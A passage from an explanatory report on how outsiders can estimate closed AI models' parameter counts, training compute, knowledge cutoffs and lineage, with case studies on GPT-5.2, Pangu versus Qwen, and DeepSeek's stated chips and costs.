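| −0.5 | yes | 0.920 | 8.3T | 0.777 | 8.4T |
| −0.5 | no | 0.878 | 3.1T | 0.826 | 4.2T |
| −1 | yes | 0.917 | 8.8T | 0.792 | 7.8T |
| −1 | no | 0.784 | 1.9T | 0.802 | 2.6T |

The estimates run from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li had picked the settings that gave the highest R², but the result depends on which open models are included. The best fit gives 8.3 trillion among all open models and 4.2 trillion among mixture-of-experts models. Sturgeon and Chan got a still higher R², 0.925, with a penalty of −0.25, but thought the resulting sizes for closed models looked too low.

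Li's conclusion was that "no single point estimate is honest" and that he should have reported a range.

### The revised version

The revision, which Li had finished by July 2026, drops the penalty, which also removes the floor. Li also removed 89 ambiguous questions and raised the number of open-weight models to 93. The fit has an R² of 0.910. To test the method, Li hid each open model's size in turn and predicted it from the other 92. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.48, and 86% were within a factor of 3. The 90% interval extends a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so for GPT-5.5's estimated 4.7 trillion parameters it runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan's estimate is at the bottom of that range.

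Li's materials are still inconsistent. The instructions in Pine AI's repository give a slightly different line, also with an R² of about 0.91. On that line, GPT-5.5's revised score of 82.6% corresponds to about 12 trillion parameters.

Removing the penalty also lowers the size estimates for cautious models. A refusal now scores the same as a wrong answer, according to *IKP*, Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry on the question set. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its overall score was 21.5 points lower. On the revised line, that drop corresponds to a model about 22 times smaller. Anthropic almost certainly didn't shrink the model that much; it probably trained the newer one to be more careful. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. The revised scoring gives estimates of 538 billion parameters for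 Claude Opus 4.7 and 2.2 trillion for GPT-4.1. With a penalty of −2, the estimates are 1.5 trillion for Opus 4.7 and 1.3 trillion for GPT-4.1.

### What held up

Sturgeon and Chan tried to refute Li's other findings, but three held up. First, recall of rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. Second, recall among models of the same size has not improved since 2023. Third, recall in mixture-of-experts models depends more on total parameters than on active ones, so a model with 600 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, recalls about as much as an ordinary model with 600 billion.

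The lack of improvement over time is the most useful of these to an outsider. Ordinary test scores rise as training methods improve. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, scores for models of the same size rise by about two points a month. On Li's questions they rise by about a tenth of a point a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so an open model from 2024 is still a fair comparison for a closed one from 2026. This could change if developers start replacing obscure web pages in their training data with text written by other models.

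Li also looked for shared wrong answers as a sign that one model descends from another. Sturgeon and Chan did not examine this method in detail.

### Why a good fit was not enough

An R² of 0.91 still allows large errors in individual estimates. The largest open-weight model has about 12,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, so an estimate that is off by a factor of 3 has little effect on R². That error matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether GPT-5.5 has 2 trillion parameters or 6 trillion.

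GPT-5.5 is also probably larger than any open model in the data. The only open models there with a trillion parameters or more are Kimi K2.5 and its successor, at about 1 trillion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion. Past that point the estimate depends on the slope of the fitted line, which depends heavily on the small models at the other end. This is how a scoring rule that mostly affected models with under a billion parameters could move the estimate for GPT-5.5 by trillions. Li's test of hiding one model at a time wouldn't reveal this, because the remaining data nearly always included both larger and smaller models.

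Even inside the range, a developer's choices in post-training can make the method's estimates badly wrong. Li's revised line gives 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, seven times too many, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Closed models get a lot of post-training, and no outsider knows exactly what kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a further problem because it was the landmark that defined tier 6, so it was bound to do well there. Li's first version estimated it at 40.8 trillion parameters, and the revision leaves it out of the main results.

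These errors arise even when nobody is trying to cheat. A developer could also make its model look smaller by training it to refuse obscure questions. Pine AI's repository lists a document on how cheaply an operator could game its estimate, along with a proposal for a more resistant version. Testing a model costs between $0.10 and $3, so the method is an easy first look at any model on public sale. It is of little use against a state that keeps its best model private, because outsiders can't question that model.

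### Price and speed

An older approach, often called inference economics, starts from the cost of running a model. To produce a token, the chips must read the model's active parameters from memory, so a larger model is slower or needs more hardware. A provider can spread the cost by serving many users at once, but then each user waits longer. A model's size therefore limits how fast and how cheaply a provider can sell its output.

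Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used price and speed to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4, and delivered 100 to 150 tokens a second to each user. Erdil assumed that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and that an Nvidia H200 chip cost $3 an hour, then calculated the speeds and prices possible for GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. GPT-4o looked like a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size, with around 200 billion parameters. Erdil said the estimate could easily be off by a factor of 2.

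That range is narrower than Li's, but it is Erdil's own judgement, whereas Li measured his errors on models of known size. Erdil's estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less than a quarter of the original GPT-4's size, also depends largely on the assumption that Anthropic charges well above its costs. Anthropic sold Sonnet's output at $15 per million tokens and about 60 tokens a second, and Erdil thought that a very well optimised system might serve even GPT-4 at that price and speed without losing money.

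Margins are hard to guess. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that different providers often sell the same model at prices that differ by up to a factor of ten. Costs are also uncertain. Epoch AI warns in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that its calculations depend on which model it assumes and which number format the chips use.

Estimating size from price alone works much worse. In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti fitted a curve to open models' prices and sizes and applied it to closed ones. They estimated 46 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.7, with a range from 14 to 150 trillion. For GPT-5.2 Pro, which costs far more than any model they had fitted, they estimated about 145,000 trillion. They call that figure likely inaccurate and included it to show where the method stops working.

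Based on their scores, Li's revised line puts GPT-4 at about 620 billion parameters and GPT-4o at about 390 billion. That would make GPT-4o nearly two thirds the size of GPT-4, whereas Erdil's figures make it an eighth. One possible explanation is that GPT-4 had room for many more facts than it learned. A model has to see a rare fact often enough to remember it, and Erdil describes how developers later moved to smaller models trained on more text. But Erdil's figures could also be wrong.

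In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a more direct method to learn about the architecture of closed models. They worked out the hidden dimension (the length of the list of numbers a model uses to represent each token) of some OpenAI models from the token probabilities that OpenAI's API returned. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the technique.

### From parameters to compute

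Suppose that GPT-5.5 does have 1.5 trillion parameters. The formula from the previous section, 6 × active parameters × tokens, still needs two more inputs. If an eighth of the parameters are active, that makes about 190 billion. The number of training tokens then makes all the difference:

| Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| 15 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 150 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

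The smaller count is about what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and it would put GPT-5.5 slightly below the estimate for GPT-4. The larger count would put it within the hardware range for GPT-4.5. Both are possible. Erdil points out that Meta did something similar between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, increasing the training compute while keeping the size the same.

The active share is also a guess. It is about 6% in the example of a model with 37 billion of its 600 billion parameters active, and using that share would halve both figures in the table. Combining this uncertainty with Sturgeon and Chan's interval for the size and the two token counts gives a 650-fold range, from 1.4 × 10²⁴ to 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. As with the GPT-4.5 ranges, multiplying the extremes overstates the uncertainty, but these figures also leave out post-training.

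A parameter count is more useful alongside an estimate of training compute from chips and time, because it can help check that estimate. If the hardware estimate were 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and the model had 190 billion active parameters, OpenAI would have needed about 175 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. An outsider could then ask whether OpenAI is likely to have had that much text, or whether it used the chips for something else much of the time.

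## GPT-5.2: dating a model and finding out whether it was trained anew

An estimate of parameters or compute applies to a training run, so an outsider also needs to know which products came from the same run. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. OpenAI paid for one pretraining run if the three share a base model, and for at least two if GPT-5.2 has its own.

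The question had already been raised when GPT-5.2 came out. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis on 28 November, said that OpenAI had not produced a successful, "broadly deployed" frontier model from a full-scale pretraining run since GPT-4o, in May 2024. The article is mostly about Google's chips. It makes the claim to contrast OpenAI with Google's Gemini 3, and gives no evidence for it.

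The claim can be true only if GPT-4.5 does not count as broadly deployed, because that model, released in February 2025, came from a large new pretraining run. The claim covers GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but not GPT-5.2, which came out 13 days after the claim. In a 2026 article, SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI "has overcome their pre-training issues", but the fix could have come in time for GPT-5.2 or only for a later model.

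OpenAI's launch documents don't settle whether GPT-5.2 was trained anew. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) introduces GPT-5.2 as "the latest model family in the GPT-5 series", which suggests an update, but its training section doesn't mention a base model. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, wrote in its launch post that GPT-5.2 had a new architecture. That would make it hard to reuse the old weights, but the claim comes from a marketing post.

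### What a cutoff date shows

OpenAI lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.2. The eleven-month jump suggests, but doesn't prove, that GPT-5.2 was trained anew.

Testing a model's knowledge of dated events gives the earliest date on which the developer could have finished collecting data. If a model without web search can name the winner of a close match played in August 2025, then some of its training happened after the match. Although a developer can train a model to hide what it knows, it can't train a model to know an unpredictable result in advance. These tests would therefore be useful under a treaty that froze training on a certain day. Knowledge of later events would be evidence of a breach, though not of a large one, since a little extra training on recent news might be enough to produce it.

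The cutoff doesn't show when training began. A developer can continue pretraining an old base model on newer text, a step often called mid-training. GPT-5.2's cutoff therefore fits a run that started from random weights in September 2025, a run that started in the spring and added newer data along the way, or a 2024 base model trained further on a year of newer text.

A newly trained model can also look older than it is. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured a model's cutoff separately for different sources in its training data. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted each version. They called the month whose versions a model predicted best its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. For models trained on the Pile, an open dataset that includes a Wikipedia copy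 from March 2020, the method correctly gave March 2020. The training data for the RedPajama models included a copy from March 2023, but the models predicted versions from 2019 best.

To find out why, the team searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of open training data. New crawls of the web contained many old pages, including old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers try to remove duplicates before training, but their filters miss copies that differ in a few sentences, so the old versions can outnumber the current one. One Falcon model predicted the early 2020 version of Wikipedia best even though its developers had excluded wikipedia.org.

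A new model trained on a largely unchanged archive of the web will therefore have knowledge that looks old, and an outsider could mistake it for an old base model. Outsiders can't run this test on GPT-5.2 anyway, because it requires the probabilities that the model assigns to a given text.

### The gap before release

The training summaries that OpenAI publishes under EU law contain dates that its launch documents lack. The table uses OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), and the summary for GPT-6 Astra. Where OpenAI gave only a month, days are counted from the end of that month.

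| Model | Crawl ended | Latest data | Released | Days from crawl to release | Days from latest data to release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | August 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 102 | 102 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | February 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 113 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | May 2026 | 6 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 95 | 28 |

If the run started after the last page was collected, the gap limits how long it could have lasted. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed would need about 15 days for the 5 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. OpenAI could have done a run of that size in September 2025 and still had nearly three months for post-training and tests. A run of 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, the middle of the hardware range for GPT-4.5, would take 76 days on the same cluster and leave less than four weeks for post-training and tests.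 The gap therefore makes a very large run from scratch on August data unlikely, unless OpenAI added the newest data partway through, and it rules out little else.

The dates OpenAI gives for its data are imprecise. It wrote that the GPT-5.2 data includes "some data collected no later than August 2025", which, read literally, doesn't exclude later data. For Astra, it gave the crawling period as March 2013 to May 2026, but OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so the period either includes pages that somebody else collected or refers to when the pages were written.

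The time between releases is even weaker evidence. GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, which is too little time to develop one after the other, but a large company works on several models in parallel.

There is also an economic argument that developers should replace their base models often. Suppose a company spends $250 million a month running its main model. A new base model that is 40% cheaper to run would save $100 million a month, which could quickly pay for a modest pretraining run. The argument leaves out staff time and the work of redoing the post-training, which may cost more than the chips. It also fits GPT-5.2 badly, because OpenAI raised the price from $1.25 to $1.75 per million input tokens and from $10 to $14 per million output tokens.

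### Recall of dated events

Instead of relying on one stated date, an outsider can ask a model about events from each month and see where its knowledge fades.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, did this with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven a week. They sampled some 80,000 news items, had a DeepSeek model draft about 8,400 questions from them, and kept those that nobody could have answered before the event, throwing out, for example, one about the date of Cinco de Mayo. The same model, given a second prompt, graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm then looked for dates at which the average score dropped abruptly.

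GPT-4o's score dropped at the end of October 2023, the month OpenAI states as its cutoff. Grok-4's score dropped in November 2024, which also matches the cutoff xAI states, although Grok-4 gave a date about a year earlier when asked. The match was poor for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Its score dropped in September 2023, but OpenAI states a cutoff in mid-2024.

Many models' scores dropped twice. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and then continued training it on a smaller amount of later data.

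Their own results give a reason to doubt this. At least eleven of the models, from nine companies, have their first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023. They include Kimi K2, Google's Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models. Nine companies are unlikely to have all stopped their main data collection within a week of each other. A change in the questions, or in the web text that all of them used, is a likelier cause. Somebody who tested only Claude Sonnet 4 could not have noticed the shared dates.

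The last drop is a better sign of common ancestry. DeepSeek developed V3-0324, R1-0528 and V3.1 from the same pretraining run, and their last drops fall on 1, 15 and 22 July 2024. Their refusal rates were 40%, 18% and 31%, so refusals changed the scores but had little effect on the date of the last drop.

LLMLagBench came out a month before GPT-5.2. Contributors to an online forum later tried something similar on the GPT-5 series, asking about the deaths of notable people and plotting accuracy by month of death. The curves for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had similar shapes, with a dip for late 2023, and the three newer models seemed to have been refreshed with data from early 2024. GPT-5.2's curve had no such dip. It was lower overall and sagged from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the period the new cutoff was supposed to have added.

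This supports the SemiAnalysis claim for the models up to GPT-5.1 and suggests that GPT-5.2 was built on a different base model. GPT-5.2 got about half as many answers right as GPT-5.1. OpenAI could have caused that by training the same base model to say "I don't know" more often. One of the experimenters checked this by plotting how often each model guessed. GPT-5.2 guessed less, but not by nearly enough to explain the lower accuracy.

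The reply doesn't deal with every kind of distortion. Post-training can leave a model in the habit of answering as if it were still mid-2024. Such a model may say that someone who died in 2025 is alive, even if its training data included the obituary. That would count as a wrong answer, not a refusal, and would produce a sag like GPT-5.2's. The absence of a dip in 2023 is better evidence, since this habit shouldn't affect it.

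### Shared wrong answers

Two models that give the same wrong date for an obscure treaty are more likely to be related than two that both know the capital of France. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) applied this idea to the 400 questions in tiers 5 and 6 of its question set for estimating model sizes. For each pair of models, it took the questions that both got wrong without refusing and calculated the share on which they gave the same wrong answer.

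Li set the thresholds from pairs of models whose relationship seemed clear. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro shared 56% of their wrong answers, while models from different companies typically shared none, with a mean of 2%. He took a share of at least 30% as a sign of the same base model, provided that the two models also overlapped heavily in what they got right. Between 10% and 30%, he took one model to be descended from the other, or both from a common ancestor. Below 10%, he classed the newer model as retrained if he had at least ten questions to compare.

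| Pair | Share of identical wrong answers | Questions both got wrong | Li's reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 to 5.1, 5.1 to 5.2, 5.2 Pro to 5.3, 5.3 to 5.4 | below 0.10 each | 11 to 48 | retrained each time |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.10 | 69 | related |
| Claude Opus 4 to 4.1 | 0.89 | 9 | related |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 0.09 | 33 | retrained |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 0.00 | 15 | retrained |
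| Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash | 0.02 | 48 | retrained |

Some of these results agree with what the developers have disclosed. Anthropic described Opus 4.1 as a post-training update of Opus 4, and gave a cutoff of August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Opus 4.7.

The samples are very small, however. With 11 questions, one shared wrong answer gives 0.09 and two give 0.18, so a single answer separates "retrained" from "related". If two related models truly share a fifth of their wrong answers, they would share at most one out of 11 about a third of the time, and Li would wrongly class the newer one as retrained. With 48 questions, the chance of this mistake is under 3%. Opus 4.6 is borderline, since it shares about 3 of 33 wrong answers with Opus 4.5 and a fourth would have changed the verdict. Anthropic lists the same cutoff, August 2025, for both.

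The test also links models that are probably unrelated. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 gave the same wrong answer on 38% of 21 questions, so by this measure GPT-5 would be closer to Grok-4 than to GPT-5.1. Li compared about 14,000 pairs across companies, so a few high scores are expected by chance. Training on the same synthetic text can also produce high scores. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored at least 0.30 against Grok-3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several others, and Li thinks this is because so many companies used it to generate training data in 2024.

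The bigger problem for GPT-5.2 is that Li's test finds a retraining at every step in the series. That includes the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, where the forum curves show a common base and SemiAnalysis claimed that OpenAI had no new one to deploy. At least one of these sources must be wrong. Li cautions that the test can't distinguish a run from scratch from a "substantially changed base". The score can also fall a long way without a new start. DeepSeek's V3 and V3.1 have the same base, yet they share only 23% of their wrong answers, and a lot of reinforcement learning might push the score below 10%. If so, Li would have found the same result for the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 whether or not OpenAI had pretrained a new model.

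His size estimates also don't show whether GPT-5.2 has a new base model. GPT-5.1 answered 68.7% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 Pro 68.8%, and one would expect such close scores whether the two share a base model or have different ones of about the same size.

### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI published its training summary for GPT-5.2 on 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the release and three days before the EU began enforcing the requirement to publish one. Under "Model dependencies", OpenAI denied that it had made GPT-5.2 by modifying or fine-tuning a "prior model". This is the most direct evidence on whether GPT-5.2 was trained anew, and it comes from a document that the law requires.

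The other entries are broad. OpenAI ticked the top box for text (more than 10 trillion tokens), images (more than a billion) and audio (more than a million hours), and the middle box for video (10,000 to a million hours). The only dataset it named is Common Crawl, a public web archive. It also disclosed that GPT-5, its o-series reasoning models and models of the GPT-4 family had generated some of the training data. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the same answers on text, images and audio but ticked the top box for video. This weakly suggests that the two models had different training data, but the ranges are too wide to show more.

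The term "prior model" is ambiguous because base models are usually not for sale. If OpenAI had made both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 from one unreleased base model, neither would be a fine-tune of the other, and a lawyer might defend the statement as true. The more natural reading is that OpenAI pretrained GPT-5.2 separately. Together with the missing dip in the recall curve, the statement makes a new base model more likely than not.

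OpenAI added that its answers on the types and quantities of data apply to GPT-5.2 and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", but did not define "lifecycle". The obvious candidates for these later releases are GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-5.4 is also August 2025, and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main comparison model. However, Li classed both GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 as retrained.

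The two are compatible, because the sentence about later releases covers only the data. OpenAI could have trained GPT-5.4 from scratch on the same collection and still relied on the GPT-5.2 summary. A simpler explanation is that heavy post-training caused a false positive for retraining in Li's test, as it may have done with GPT-5.1. The forum curves show GPT-5.4 doing better than GPT-5.3 on events from early 2025, but that could come from new pretraining data or just better post-training.

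Even specialists seem unsure where one lifecycle ends. The AI Accountability Lab found separate summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra. It counts the summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra as missing, although OpenAI might say that the GPT-5.5 summary covers them. Its lists of found and missing summaries both omit GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Without summaries for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, there is nothing to compare with OpenAI's answers for GPT-5.2.

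OpenAI made the same denial for GPT-5.5 and Astra. Most other evidence on GPT-5.5 supports the denial. Li's score rose from about 72% for GPT-5.4 to 82.6%, the cutoff moved to December 2025, and OpenAI doubled or nearly doubled the prices of both input and output.

Other companies' summaries help less. The lab found summaries for Gemini 3 Pro but not for several later Gemini models, including 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash. It found them for Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, but not for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, the borderline pair in Li's test. In the Opus 5 summary, Anthropic answered "Not applicable" on dependencies. AIAL's review of that summary, *Claude Opus 5*, notes that Anthropic describes its data only at a high level and does not list the models that generated synthetic data. An outsider therefore can't use the summary to trace distillation from an earlier Claude.

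### Pangu and Qwen: when the weights are public

Outsiders who have both models' weights can compare them directly, but they can still reach the wrong conclusion. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei had published Pangu's weights only days earlier. The group calculated the standard deviation of certain weights in each layer, which gave one curve per model. The two curves had a correlation of 0.927.

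Huawei denied training Pangu on top of another company's model but acknowledged using some open-source code. Critics of the fingerprint pointed out that it reduces billions of weights to a few numbers per layer. Different teams using similar methods may well produce models with similar curves, and critics who repeated the calculation on other pairs of models also found high correlations. A correlation of 0.927 means little until someone works out how often unrelated models reach it.

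Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford published a better-founded test the same year. It relies on the order of the units inside a layer being arbitrary. Shuffling the units and adjusting their connections to match produces a model that gives exactly the same answers. If two models were trained independently, shuffling the units of one should leave it about as similar to the other as before. If they share an ancestor, their units still line up, so shuffling one model makes it far less similar to the other.

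A checker might make 99 shuffled copies. If the models are independent, the original has a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest match of all 100. This gives the test a known error rate, which HonestAGI's correlation lacked. Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair. The tests still worked after thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

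The simple version only works on two models with the same architecture, and Pangu and Qwen have different ones. A dishonest developer could also defeat it by shuffling the units before publishing the weights. In these cases the team compares how the two models' units respond to the same text, which is harder to disguise but no longer gives an exact error rate.

None of this is possible from outside for GPT-5.2, because OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-5.2 and its predecessors private. But the test needs only the two weight files, and a developer or a state could let an inspector run it on the kind of sealed cluster that Shavit described. The inspector would also need some assurance that the files are the models in use and, if the dispute is about when training took place, proof of each file's date.

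## DeepSeek: checking a developer's account of its cost, chips and sources

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, publishes the weights of its main models, so outsiders can run tests on them that they can't run on GPT-5.2, whose weights OpenAI keeps secret. For DeepSeek-V3, it also published the number of chips, the hours and the amount of text used in training. The account drew attention because DeepSeek said the training run cost less than $6 million and claimed performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Critics have since disputed the cost, the chips and the origin of some of the training data.

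### The V3 figures

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. It matches the H100's peak speed for AI training but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The US banned sales of the H800 to China as well in October 2023.

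| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek also wrote that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on its cluster. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 2,664,000 GPU-hours and 54 days, which agrees with the table and with DeepSeek's statement that pretraining took less than two months. The agreement shows only that the arithmetic is consistent, since DeepSeek could have calculated each number from the others.

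A better check compares the GPU-hours with the amount of computation training required. The counting formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2,664,000 hours, H800s running at their 16-bit peak could do 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so DeepSeek's chips would have run at about 35% of peak. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B also give 35%.

The match looks a little better than it is, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit format. Measured against the higher 8-bit peak, utilisation was only 17%. That is low, but mixture-of-experts models move a lot of data between chips, and the H800's links are slow. A high figure would have been more suspicious, because understating the GPU-hours would make utilisation look impossibly high. Training a model of this shape on this much text would have taken about 460,000 GPU-hours even at the full 8-bit peak, and DeepSeek claimed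 nearly six times that.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours with the 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that performs about as well or worse, and treats the gap as evidence that better methods can make up for a lack of chips. Nearly all of the gap comes from the number of active parameters. Llama has 11 times as many as V3, and Meta used about 5% more tokens, so training it took 11.5 times as many operations and 11.6 times as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining. DeepSeek's chips therefore did almost exactly as much useful work per hour as Meta's. The surprising claim is that a model with 37 billion active parameters can perform as well as one with 405 billion, which anyone can test by downloading both.

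### What consistent figures leave open

Anyone can count the parameters in the published files, but the token count and the hours come only from DeepSeek, and the check is loose enough to hide a large error in either. If DeepSeek had trained on 30 trillion tokens in the same number of hours, utilisation would have been 35% of the 8-bit peak, which is just as believable. The check can catch careless lies and honest mistakes, but a developer that wanted to deceive people could use the formula to choose a number of hours that fits.

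It does establish that a run of the claimed size is enough to produce a model like V3. It can't establish that there was no other run, which DeepSeek never claimed. DeepSeek states in the report that the cost leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments" (an ablation removes one feature of a model to see how much it mattered). During post-training, DeepSeek also distilled reasoning ability into V3 from a teacher model in its R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours in the table can hardly include training that model.

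DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million by multiplying its GPU-hours by an assumed rental price, although it trained the model on what it called "our cluster", so the figure isn't what it spent. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, the same hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

Outsiders' estimates of the company's total chips were much larger. In January 2025, when the release of R1 shook the stock market, Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which US rules barred it from buying. Wang offered no evidence. At the end of that month SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 GPUs, but of several types from the H100's generation, Hopper. It thought that around 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 H100s, and it put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion. SemiAnalysis relied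 on its own tracking of the chip supply chain, which outsiders couldn't check in detail. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had certainly bought chips early, acquiring 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2021, before the export controls, according to *DeepSeek accused of using smuggled NVIDIA chips*.

These estimates don't contradict DeepSeek's account of V3. A cluster of 2,048 H800s would be a fifth of the H800s that SemiAnalysis estimated, and a company with $1.6 billion of servers can complete a final run costing $5.6 million. In early 2025, many people mistook the cost of that one run for the cost of building a competitor to OpenAI.

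In a later paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, for 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s. The two figures agree at $2 an hour, and again they exclude the base model. DeepSeek acknowledged in the supplementary material that it had also used older A100s for early experiments, so the H800s in the V3 report were not all of its hardware.

Evidence cited by a critic supports DeepSeek's claim to have used H800s. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the US House committee on China, complained that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help. He cited records of work to optimise R1 for H800s. These are good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, but they don't show whether it also used other chips.

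### Claims about Blackwell chips

The dispute over DeepSeek's next model concerned Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper, which the US has never allowed to be exported to China. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* claimed, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek was using several thousand of them. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the sources said people installed the chips in data centres in countries where the sale was legal, waited for the equipment makers to inspect them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen nothing to substantiate this and thought it far-fetched.

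On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official, also anonymous, made the claim on the government's behalf. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, which were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, but wouldn't say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek didn't respond.

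The US government published no evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had its own intelligence or was repeating what journalists had heard. The official added that DeepSeek was expected to remove the technical indicators of American chips from the model. This made the claim harder to refute, because finding no such indicators would also be consistent with it.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

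DeepSeek released V4 in late April 2026 in two sizes. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives parameter and token counts but omits the chips, hours and cost, which the introduction to the V3 report included. Outsiders can still use the parameter and token counts to calculate the number of operations. The last column of the table shows how long pretraining would have taken on the V3 cluster at the speed DeepSeek reported for V3.

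| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Operations (FLOP) | Days on 2,048 H800s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 54 |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 41 |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 160 |

Sixteen months passed between the releases of V3 and V4, so DeepSeek could have pretrained both V4 models on its old H800s. Pretraining would have been slow, but V4's size does not require Blackwells.

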